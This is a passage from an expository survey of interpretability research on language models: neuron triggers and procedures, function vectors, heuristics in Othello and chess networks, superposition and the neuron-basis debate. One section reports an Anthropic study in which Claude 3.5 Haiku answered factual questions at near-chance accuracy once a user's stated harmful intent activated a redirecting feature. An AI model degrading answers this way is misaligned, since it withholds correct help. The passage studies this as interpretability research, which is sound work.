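The original swaps can't settle this, because the two theories predict different answers only when the old and new last digits are more than 5 apart. In one of the examples, the last digit of 578 becomes 2. The rough-size theory then predicts 582, the closest number ending in 2, while digit circuits without a carry give 572. Baeumel and colleagues found more movement towards answers like 572, which is some evidence for digit circuits in Llama-3-8B, although their average includes pairs for which both theories predict the same answer. Some of the 30 points of probability that went to unexpected answers in their main experiment could also have gone to numbers in the neighbouring ten, as the rough-size theory predicts. Sorting the existing results by the distance between the two last digits would be an easy first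 check.

A different test is needed to tell whether the circles account for everything the heuristic neurons do. Researchers could take the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified for addition, keep only the part of their output that lies on the circles and the line, and replace the rest with its average. If accuracy stayed high, the heuristics would be parts of a rotation. If it fell sharply, the neurons would be contributing something to the answer that the helix doesn't capture.

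## Whether triggers can be separated from procedures

Nikankin and colleagues labelled arithmetic neurons, one of which fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of some answers. The condition that makes it fire is its trigger, and its effect on the scores is its procedure. A rule such as "if the units differ, convert both to metres" has the same two parts.

Distinguishing triggers from procedures helps explain mistakes. If a model answers that 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, it may be unable to convert centimetres, or it may be able to but nothing triggered the conversion. Qwen3-4B-Thinking often converts units when it writes out its reasoning, so a wrong short answer from that model would not prove that it lacks the procedure. Practice at converting units would help a model that lacks the procedure, but it might not fix a missing trigger.

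### What the claim requires

An analyst can describe any step at all as "if C, do O" by choosing a C that is always true, so the claim has to be about how the network is built. Suppose a step adds a vector to the residual stream:

change to the stream = *c*(*x*) · *o*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *c*(*x*) is how strongly the step runs, and *o*(*x*) is what it adds. The trigger and the procedure are separable if an experimenter can replace either *c* or *o* without changing the other, and the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

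An experimenter can force the procedure to run on an input that doesn't meet its trigger condition. If the procedure is to give the opposite of a word, forcing it should produce "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall". If the model instead produces "cold" after every word, the forced state contained that answer rather than the procedure.

The experimenter can also look for unrelated conditions that trigger the same procedure. If the model uses the same components to produce opposites whether it is given an instruction or a list of examples, the procedure is not specific to either condition.

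Blocking is the reverse of forcing. The condition is present, and the experimenter can detect it inside the network, but the procedure doesn't run.

None of these tests is decisive alone. Forcing can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Two conditions may trigger two similar procedures that look like one in a coarse analysis. Blocking requires independent evidence that the network detected the condition, which usually comes from a probe or a learned feature and has the problems described earlier.

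### One neuron

The two parts are easiest to find in a gated neuron, the kind that recent models such as Llama and Qwen use. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes such a neuron by three weight vectors, a gate vector *g*, a linear input vector *u* and an output vector *v*:

contribution = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*) × *v*, where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

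Here *x* is the residual stream at the neuron's position. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero, so it works like a gate that opens when *g* · *x* is positive. The table shows examples with invented values.

| Gate, *g* · *x* | Input, *u* · *x* | SiLU(gate) | The neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 *v* |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 *v* |
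| −4 | 2 | −0.07 | −0.14 *v* |
| −4 | −2 | −0.07 | 0.14 *v* |

The gate and the input are both part of the trigger, because the network computes both from the stream and together they set the activation. The procedure is adding or subtracting the vector *v*. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, that the four combinations of gate and input signs can have quite different functions. A single neuron may therefore have one trigger for adding *v* and another for subtracting it.

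Within the neuron, the separation is exact, because editing *g* or *u* changes only when the neuron fires and editing *v* changes only what it writes. It is less clear whether the separation helps us understand what neurons do, and several studies from late 2026 are relevant to that question.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire didn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the triggers might see a jumble, but the neuron's output is simple. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

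Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is good evidence that triggers can be separated from procedures, because a neuron's output vector still works away from the layer where its trigger is computed.

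A neuron's activations and its output vector are also useful separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used activations to detect harmful text and output vectors to steer models. The activations generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

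The *Neuron Persona Library* reports the largest forcing experiment. It is a public collection of Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" with each of the model's 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down, one at a time. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model no longer claimed to be an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one layer 7 neuron was pushed up.

These results are weak evidence about what the neurons normally do, because each push started at 1.25 times the typical length of the entire residual stream vector, and the makers reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. Using a single prompt also makes it impossible to tell a procedure from a fixed answer. A neuron that makes the model talk about viruses whatever the question, and one that makes it adopt a persona suited to the question, could produce the same reply to this prompt.

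### Neurons with several modes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drove a neuron to fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with by far the largest causal effect, and the rest had only a few modes. A language model given a short written description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so the description only had to be roughly right. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such simulation could have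 repaired.

A neuron writes the same vector *v* in all its modes, varying only in sign and size, so its modes can differ only in what triggers the neuron and in how later components respond to *v*. If only the triggers differ, the neuron has several triggers and one procedure, like the one for "John". If later components respond differently, *v* alone doesn't determine the procedure, because part of it lies in other neurons. Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's roles by its interactions with other components, so a complete description of what a neuron does has to include those interactions.

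### Attention heads

An attention head also has separate weights for the trigger (queries and keys) and the procedure (values). Unlike a neuron's output vector, a value depends on what is at the position the head attends to. The procedure is to copy a certain kind of information, so what the head copies varies from prompt to prompt.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how far an attention head's behaviour in a given text departs from its average for the same kinds of token. It splits this difference into unusual attention and unusual content at the attended positions. Early in training, replacing every head in three Pythia models with its average did not make predictions worse. Later in training it did, partly because attention had become correlated with the content it carried.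 The weights that determine where a head attends and what it copies remain separate, but training adjusts them to each other.

### Function vectors

The best evidence for a trigger that works apart from its original context comes from prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, up:". The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, then give the opposite of "up". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the network that carries the task from the examples to the new word.

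Todd and colleagues first recorded the average output of every attention head at the last token, over many prompts for the same task. They then ran the model on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the averages one head at a time. Some insertions made the correct answer much more likely. In GPT-J, they took the 10 most effective of the model's 448 heads and added up their average outputs for the task to get the task's function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts that gave no useful examples.

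The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks, including opposites, plurals and English-to-French translation.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues counted only words that the model got right when it saw ten proper examples, so the figures are shares of an ability the model already had. Without examples, GPT-J's vector restored a little over half of that ability. Either real examples supply something the vector doesn't, or adding the vector at a single layer is a crude way to use it.

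The main check for a forced procedure is whether the answer depends on the new word, and with this vector it does. The vector is an average over prompts about many different words, so it can't contain "down" as the answer to "up". Some later part of the network has to look up the opposite, because simple addition can't produce it. If adding *v* to the representation of "hot" gave "cold", and adding *v* to "cold" gave "hot", then adding *v* twice would change nothing and *v* would have to be zero. The vector's effect also fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, as expected if most of the layers that carry out the task had already run.

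Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the prompts they came from. Given "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it. Across 20 other layouts for prompts without examples, adding the vectors raised accuracy on the six tasks from 6% to 40%, though results varied widely.

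Later studies mostly confirm the finding. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested function vectors on 40 tasks with shuffled examples. In most models, the vectors restored accuracy to about the level of unshuffled prompts, but not in Pythia 2.8B, possibly because its heads are smaller. Adler and colleagues instead chose heads by how far their output on a task departs from their average behaviour. This takes a single forward pass, and the resulting vectors transferred tasks about as well as those built from heads tested one by one.

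*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method that takes a "task vector" directly from the residual stream instead of searching for heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that task vectors and function vectors capture similar information, but that function vectors failed to start a task in Gemma 3 models without examples. This failure is weak evidence against separability in Gemma 3, since the vector might have come from the wrong heads or been inserted at the wrong strength. But it leaves open whether the mechanism exists in every model.

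### A stated intention that disrupts an answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option factual questions. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user meant to do something harmful with the answer, the model answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

Guessing would give about the same score. If the model had always identified the right option and then given the other one, it would have scored close to zero. But it could also have reached the observed score by deliberately reversing some answers and leaving the others alone, so the score isn't enough to identify the process.

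The internal evidence suggests that the harmful statement interferes with the step that selects an answer. Without the statement, some attention heads attend to the option marked by an internal "correct answer" feature and carry its letter forward. With the statement, the feature was weaker overall but still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The heads, though, attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one. In the terms used for ratings, the model usually still evaluated the options correctly, and the fault arose between that evaluation and the answer. This is a case of blocking, because the condition for selecting an option was present but the usual selection didn't happen.

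The researchers traced the interference to another feature, which is normally active when the model detects a harmful request and steers the user towards an alternative. Weakening this feature restored accuracy to 93%. The same feature seems to be involved when users describe medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, or ask for help with fraud. If so, several triggers lead to the same procedure for redirecting the user.

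The trigger was harder to change than the procedure. Weakening the signal that marks the correct option as harmful did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening the same signal on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the network may assess harm across many layers and combine the results before they reach the redirecting feature, in which case there would be no single harm signal to switch off.

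Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and they come from one model. The base model was unaffected by the harmful statements and scored 100%, so post-training must have produced the effect. The researchers leave open whether post-training created the redirecting mechanism or connected an existing mechanism to new conditions. The second possibility would be a strong example of separability, since training would have changed the trigger and kept the procedure. Testing whether the base model has the same feature, and whether that feature affects the answer-selecting heads, would help determine which happened.

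### Repairing failed sums

A model may solve a sum when it appears as Python code and fail on the same sum in plain symbols. Naganna and colleagues tried to repair such failures in Llama-3-8B. They ranked the arithmetic neurons in each layer from 16 onwards, separately for symbols, word problems and code, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. They then recorded these neurons' activations at the last token of the version the model solved, and copied them into its run on the version it failed.

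Copying about 50 top-ranked neurons per layer from code or word problems into symbolic problems corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90% of failures, but copying from code gave more variable results. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures mostly come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each format. The activations copied from the successful version may have restored a trigger, allowing the model to do a sum it had failed to start, or they may have supplied the answer, since that version contained the same numbers.

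Other details in the study favour the simpler reading. A probe could recover the answer at the last token from layer 19, and the copying continued through all the later layers. The researchers gave the shared neurons labels such as "the result is in a certain range" or "the first number ends in a certain digit". In the plain-symbol version of addition, about four-fifths of the labels concerned the result and one-fifth the numbers being added. Much of the procedure that produces the answer had probably already run by the time these neurons fired.

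The design includes a mismatched control that could separate the two readings. Suppose the model fails on 36 + 59, and the experimenter copies in activations from a successful 12 + 13. The model should answer 95 if the activations only start the addition, and 25 if they carry the answer. Any other number would suggest that the copying damaged the computation. Naganna and colleagues define this control, but their discussion of the results compares matched copying only with random neurons. Random neurons presumably hold neither the trigger nor the answer, so their failure to correct the sums fits both readings. To separate the readings, the experimenter would need to count how often mismatched copying produced the other problem's answer, as well as how often it corrected the sum.

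Copying a late state can also hide what went wrong earlier. The right activations from layer 16 onwards would repair the answer even if the model had misread a number in layer 5 or used a different early circuit for symbols. Todd and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over many prompts, which removes the answer to any particular one. Researchers could do the same for arithmetic by averaging the neurons' activations over hundreds of successful additions with different results. If inserting that average repaired failed sums, it would be restoring a trigger.

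### Condition-action rules

Some classical models of human thought are made entirely of triggers and procedures. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a set of "productions", rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". In ACT-R, a later theory by John Anderson, the mind compares each rule with the contents of a few short-term stores, chooses one that matches, and carries out its action. The action changes the stores, so a different rule may match next.

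In a production model, triggers and procedures are separable because the modeller can edit a rule's condition or its action independently. This allows a precise account of some mistakes. For example, a child who works out 42 − 17 as 35 has taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. In the model, the rule for borrowing may be missing, or its condition may fail to match. A hint would help only in the second case.

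A gated neuron can carry out a simple rule of this kind. Let *p* be 1 if two lengths have different units and 0 if they don't, and let *q* be 1 if the prompt asks for a comparison and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that earlier layers have written both values to the stream, along with a constant. Then choose weights so that

gate = 20(*p* + *q* − 1.5), input = 0.1

When both conditions hold, the gate is 10 and the activation is 1.00. When only one holds, the gate is −10 and the activation's magnitude is below 0.0001. In practice, the neuron therefore adds its output vector only when both conditions hold.

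In 2024, Paul Smolensky and colleagues designed a programming language whose programs consist of condition-action rules, called productions. They wrote a compiler that turns these programs into transformer weights, and proved that the language can express any computation. A transformer can therefore run on condition-action rules alone. But the proof applies to weights written by a compiler, and training may never produce anything similar.

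Neurons also differ from ACT-R's rules in that all the neurons in a layer can fire at once, so the effect of each neuron depends on what the others add. ACT-R carries out one rule at a time, so each action takes effect on its own.

### Objections to the distinction

A production either fires or it doesn't, whereas a neuron's activation can take any value. The neuron's trigger can still be separated from its procedure, but it is harder to state what the trigger is. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which preceded the Goodfire study, describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Whether its trigger is "the Titanic" or "ships and the technology of their time" depends on the activation level used as the cut-off.

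Goodfire answers that weak activations matter little. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the specialised parts of their model, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, or about 286,000. An average over ordinary text may also hide effects on close judgments. For example, when 110 cm and 1.2 m are almost tied, a few weak activations could decide between them.

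A more serious problem arises when a trigger's strength carries information that the procedure needs. Feucht and colleagues found neurons for addition whose activations set the lengths of the arrows that add up to the answer, so calling these neurons triggers leaves out most of what they do. Function vectors also carry content, because they often encode which words are possible answers. However, Todd and colleagues found that this information alone was not enough to reproduce the vectors' effect. Some gated neurons write in nearly the same direction that they read from, so they strengthen or weaken the signal that activated them.

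An experiment could measure how much of this content the network uses. Whenever a neuron fires above some threshold, the experimenter would replace its activation with its average activation above that threshold. This would preserve whether the neuron fired but erase how strongly. If the model's answers stayed the same, the activation was serving only as a trigger. Doing this to the addition neurons should sharply reduce the model's accuracy.

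Every trigger is also the result of earlier procedures. Before a rule can respond to a difference in units, an earlier step has to compare them. A function vector starts a task, but the heads that supply it must first infer the task from the examples, which may be the harder part. In ordinary programs, too, earlier lines compute the condition of an "if" statement, and programmers still find the statement useful. But whether a step counts as a trigger or a procedure depends on the chosen point in the computation. In Anthropic's study, the redirecting feature triggers what happens to the answer-selecting heads, and is also the output of whatever process assessed the request as harmful. An explanation that blames a wrong answer on a faulty trigger therefore has to name the step that the trigger was supposed to start.

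## How far networks consist of discrete heuristics

Researchers can describe many of the neurons discussed so far as small rules. In a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one writer proposed that a network is only a bag of such heuristics, and that larger bags might be enough for far more powerful systems. The writer called the post theorising and presented it as a deliberately strong version of something that may be true.

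The post defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. It could be a Boolean operation, a piece of arithmetic or a lookup. For example, a layer of neurons might detect "Michael Jordan" and add "professional basketball player" to the residual stream. Each layer holds many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The network handles unfamiliar inputs by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training.

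This definition is broader than the ones psychologists use. Take-the-best ignores some of the available facts and is sometimes wrong, whereas the Michael Jordan lookup may never be wrong. A step that correctly converts centimetres to metres would also count as a heuristic. The thesis allows for search and planning too, if heuristics implement them. Several explanations can fit one network, so the thesis allows any set of heuristics that is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible.

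### Making the thesis testable

The author names the main weakness, which is that anything can be broken into heuristics if the bag is large enough. For a finite set of possible inputs *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, any function *f* that gives a number is a sum of lookups:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*a*₁)·[*x* = *a*₁] + *f*(*a*₂)·[*x* = *a*₂] + …

Here [*x* = *a*] is 1 if the input is *a* and 0 otherwise. Each term is local, simple and easy to read, so the stored table of 1.6 billion length comparisons is a bag of 1.6 billion heuristics. An exact conversion to metres is also a bag of heuristics, because engineers can build any digital calculation from NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Without a limit on what the bag can contain, the thesis is compatible with every possible network.

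Commenters on the post suggested making the thesis more specific by limiting how many other heuristics each heuristic depends on, or how much information passes between them. Both limits are substantive claims about a transformer, since a neuron in layer 20 takes as input a vector of thousands of numbers to which every earlier component has contributed. If the thesis holds with these limits, only a few of those contributions should matter to any one neuron, and a coarse version of each should be enough.

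The two caps still need a third. A NAND gate depends on two others and passes on a single bit, so it would satisfy almost any limit of this kind, and enough of them can compute anything. A testable version has to limit the size of the bag too. It might state that 500 heuristics, each depending on at most five others and passing on at most two bits, reproduce 95% of a model's answers on new inputs of a given kind. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

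Existing methods could test such a claim. Path patching can show how many connections into a component matter. To test the limit on information, an experimenter could round each activation to one of four levels (two bits) and check whether the model's answers change. The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would probably fail this test because their exact activations matter.

The author also warns about the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Simple rules are easier to find than complicated data structures, so researchers will report more of them regardless of how common they are in networks.

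### Local rules in Othello-GPT

The best evidence for the thesis outside arithmetic comes from the board game Othello. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by placing a disc so that the line lies between it and another of the player's own. The captured discs change colour, and a move that captures nothing is illegal. Other researchers had trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict a legal next move from lists of moves in random games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Earlier work had shown that probes could read the state of each square from the model's residual stream, and that editing this internal representation of the board changed which moves the model predicted.

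In 2024, a team that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager found that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area. One neuron in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. Another neuron suppresses the first if B4 is empty. The rule ignores who owned the discs, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other rules have to correct it. The team also found that the network repeatedly revised its estimates of squares' contents back and forth during a single pass.

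The rule did not carry over to other parts of the board. This neuron works only for that row, whereas a programmer would write one capture routine and apply it everywhere. The rule depends on a few squares and at least one identified neuron, which is also what one would expect from the proposed limits. The team's best guess was that the whole computation is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside it.

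Othello is unusually well suited to a bag of heuristics. The lines on which a new disc could capture others have 1,036 combinations of end points, or fewer if the four squares filled at the start are excluded. The network has 16,384 neurons, enough for separate rules about each line. It has only eight layers, and games last up to 60 moves, so it could not replay a full game at one move per layer. Other tasks, such as comparing two lengths or grading an essay, have far too many possible inputs to cover with separate rules for each location.

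The result also shows that the network can both have a model of the board and use heuristics, because its internal states can represent the board even if it arrives at them through heuristics.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether a network had learned an algorithm for looking ahead. They studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They used only the network, which suggests a move in one pass. It is a transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change the vector for one square without changing the others.

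The researchers chose puzzles with one clear best line: a first move, the opponent's reply, and a follow-up. Then they replaced the network's internal states, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the state at the square where the follow-up would land often damaged the choice of the first move much more than replacing the states at other squares. They also found an attention head that carries information from that square back to the target square of the first move. A probe predicted the follow-up from the network's internal states with 92% accuracy.

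The probe alone would be weak evidence, because the network may not use a property that a probe can read. Together with the patching, it is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But the puzzles came from a selected set that a weaker network failed to solve, so the result shows that look-ahead can occur, not how often it does.

A defender of the heuristics thesis could reply that the network may have memorised patterns several moves long, such as a sacrifice followed by a particular checkmate, and that the head may carry information only within those patterns. The LessWrong post leaves open whether this explanation or real look-ahead is right. The defender could also reply that real look-ahead could itself consist of heuristics. This is true, but it shows again that the unlimited thesis excludes very little.

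Unlike the Othello neuron, which works in one place, the chess head is a reusable step in a procedure if it passes information between whichever squares a line of play requires. One could test this with positions whose winning lines combine familiar moves in sequences absent from the training games. A general step should still work in these positions, but memorised patterns should fail.

### Skills without clear boundaries

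Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied how to cut a small specialist model out of a large general one. If each skill had its own set of components, engineers could keep the components a task needs and prune the rest. But they found that skills were often not confined to any set of components that pruning could isolate. By adding a penalty during further training, they could concentrate a wanted skill in fewer components, while the model lost other skills. How localized a skill is therefore depends partly on the training objective.

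This counts against the idea that each skill has its own separate components. It is weaker evidence against composed heuristics, because skills that share a rule would also be hard to separate. For example, a component that detects negation could be used in judging grammar, checking facts and translating, so removing it to delete one of these skills would harm the other two.

Another of their experiments supports the idea of composition. On an artificial task, some skills depended on simpler ones, and networks sometimes learned a complex skill only when their training data also included the simpler ones. A skill can thus have distinct prerequisites even if it isn't stored in a distinct part of the network. Both findings are compatible with Michaud's earlier proposal, from 2023, that networks acquire abilities in discrete units, because the proposal concerns what a network learns and doesn't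 specify where the network stores it.

### Pattern matching in everyday reasoning

Most judgments that people ask of language models are not about board games or arithmetic. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on ordinary situations. A typical item is "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali". Turning around doesn't change what is north of Ali, so a person or language model using an abstract model of directions should give the same answer for a painting and for a city.

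People were right 58% of the time on items about nearby objects such as the painting and 64% on items about distant places such as Milwaukee. When the relation was "in front of", which does change, the figures were 67% and 75%. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched people's, also did worse on the nearby versions. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at .89.

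Changing one word could also cause errors. People and models did well when soup was on a stove and Ali turned the stove on. They often failed when the soup was on the table instead, and the better of the two options was that it gets colder. In a second group of 70 people, accuracy on a first attempt at a question correlated .60 with accuracy on a repeat, so guessing doesn't explain these errors.

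Studdiford and Lupyan then used pairs of slightly different prompts to identify neurons in the models that responded to particular content, such as the kind of object, and neurons that responded to the abstract structure of the situation. They found both kinds. When they disturbed these neurons, they found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the resemblance to human answers.

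That is evidence about why models resemble people, not about why they answer correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, against 71% for people, but both resembled people less than gemma-4-12b did, which scored 61%. Structure-sensitive neurons could contribute more to the answers of a stronger model. The researchers also accept that content-sensitive mechanisms might together produce behaviour that follows an abstract rule.

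In the study's account of pattern matching, the whole content of a situation cues the response, and the entire system settles on an answer, somewhat like an analogue computer. This is very different from a bag of discrete heuristics, such as a rule that depends on three squares of a board. The study is good evidence against fully abstract reasoning in these models, but it does not settle whether the patterns are made up of separable parts.

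### Superposition and learned features

Neurons were the obvious place to look for any discrete pieces until researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

Two numbers can represent three features if the features' directions are 120° apart: A = (0, 1), B = (−0.87, −0.5) and C = (0.87, −0.5). To read a feature, a later component multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products.

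| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one feature is present, a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes all the interference, but when two are present, both readings fall by half. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network gains a third feature and its readings are rarely distorted. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of only about 0.03.

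This arrangement makes the individual numbers harder to interpret. The second number in the example changes whenever any of the three features appears, so it does not correspond to any one of them. Experiments with tiny networks in 2022 confirmed that training can produce such arrangements when features are rare.

Researchers responded by trying to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state *x* as a constant plus a few of many learned directions:

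*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f* values. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero. Ideally, each direction *d* then corresponds to one feature. For several years much of the field studied these learned features instead of neurons, and the transcoders used to build attribution graphs work on the same principle.

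*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features because the feature directions aren't aligned with individual neurons, but those directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Features could also be non-linear, or a network could build representations by composition without having separate features.

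### The return to neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that much of the field, including him, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where a famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026), he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another example, the network seemed to store a car feature across neurons for dogs for later use. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, reports that no later neuron reads the combination.

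He also retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained network were. Superposition predicts that a smaller network, having less room, should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, he found instead that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

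He proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones, to explain neurons that still seem to mix topics. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result could think the phrase and the letters were unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata's main estimate concerns neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation counted separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference doesn't measure how much more interpretable networks have become. He also warns that the 90% figure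 depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among those who dispute the claim. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, since Hilton's is about how much of a whole model people understand and Cammarata's is about whether single parts have describable jobs. Knowing what most of the parts do would not necessarily explain what the whole model does.

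Some evidence from image models supports the critics. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret than those from neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet predates the improvements he credits. That reply would limit his claim to modern architectures, but most of the claim's practical interest lies there.

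Part of the disagreement is about the word "monosemantic", the opposite of polysemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria in current use. A unit might count as monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel arguably plays one causal role, but it does not fire on a coherent set of inputs. The paper treats two conditions as essential, that the unit corresponds to one causally relevant variable and that splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

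Shone and Dunlap come closer to meeting the causal criterion than Cammarata's audit does, because they examine what each neuron adds to the output. They find that about 1% or less of neurons add two unrelated concepts at once, which is a serious problem for the view that neurons are hopelessly tangled. However, a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different one in another.

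They also found that facts remain spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model recalled facts through several interpretable paths. For example, some neurons might promote Illinois cities and others state capitals when the model recalls the capital of Illinois, so an engineer could understand all of them and still have no single neuron to edit.

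### Legible, few and independent

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that a network's components are legible, that few of them matter to any one judgment, and that they act independently. The evidence for these claims differs greatly, and any one could be true of a network without the others. For example, a network's answer could be the "exclusive or" of two neurons, one for "the left number is larger" and one for "the left unit is larger". Both neurons are legible and there are only two, but they don't act independently, because each one, when active, reverses the other's effect on the answer.

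The case for legible components is the strongest of the three. Besides the audits, Tigges and colleagues used short descriptions of neurons to write text that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were uninformative. They also report that some neurons are polysemantic and that their descriptions work best for strong activations. The evidence is weaker that legible components add up to a legible account of an answer. In 2025, researchers who used attribution graphs found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

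Whether only a few components matter depends on what is being explained. inneratom-ai counted the neurons needed to keep extra prediction error within the 2.9% limit in four families of models.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
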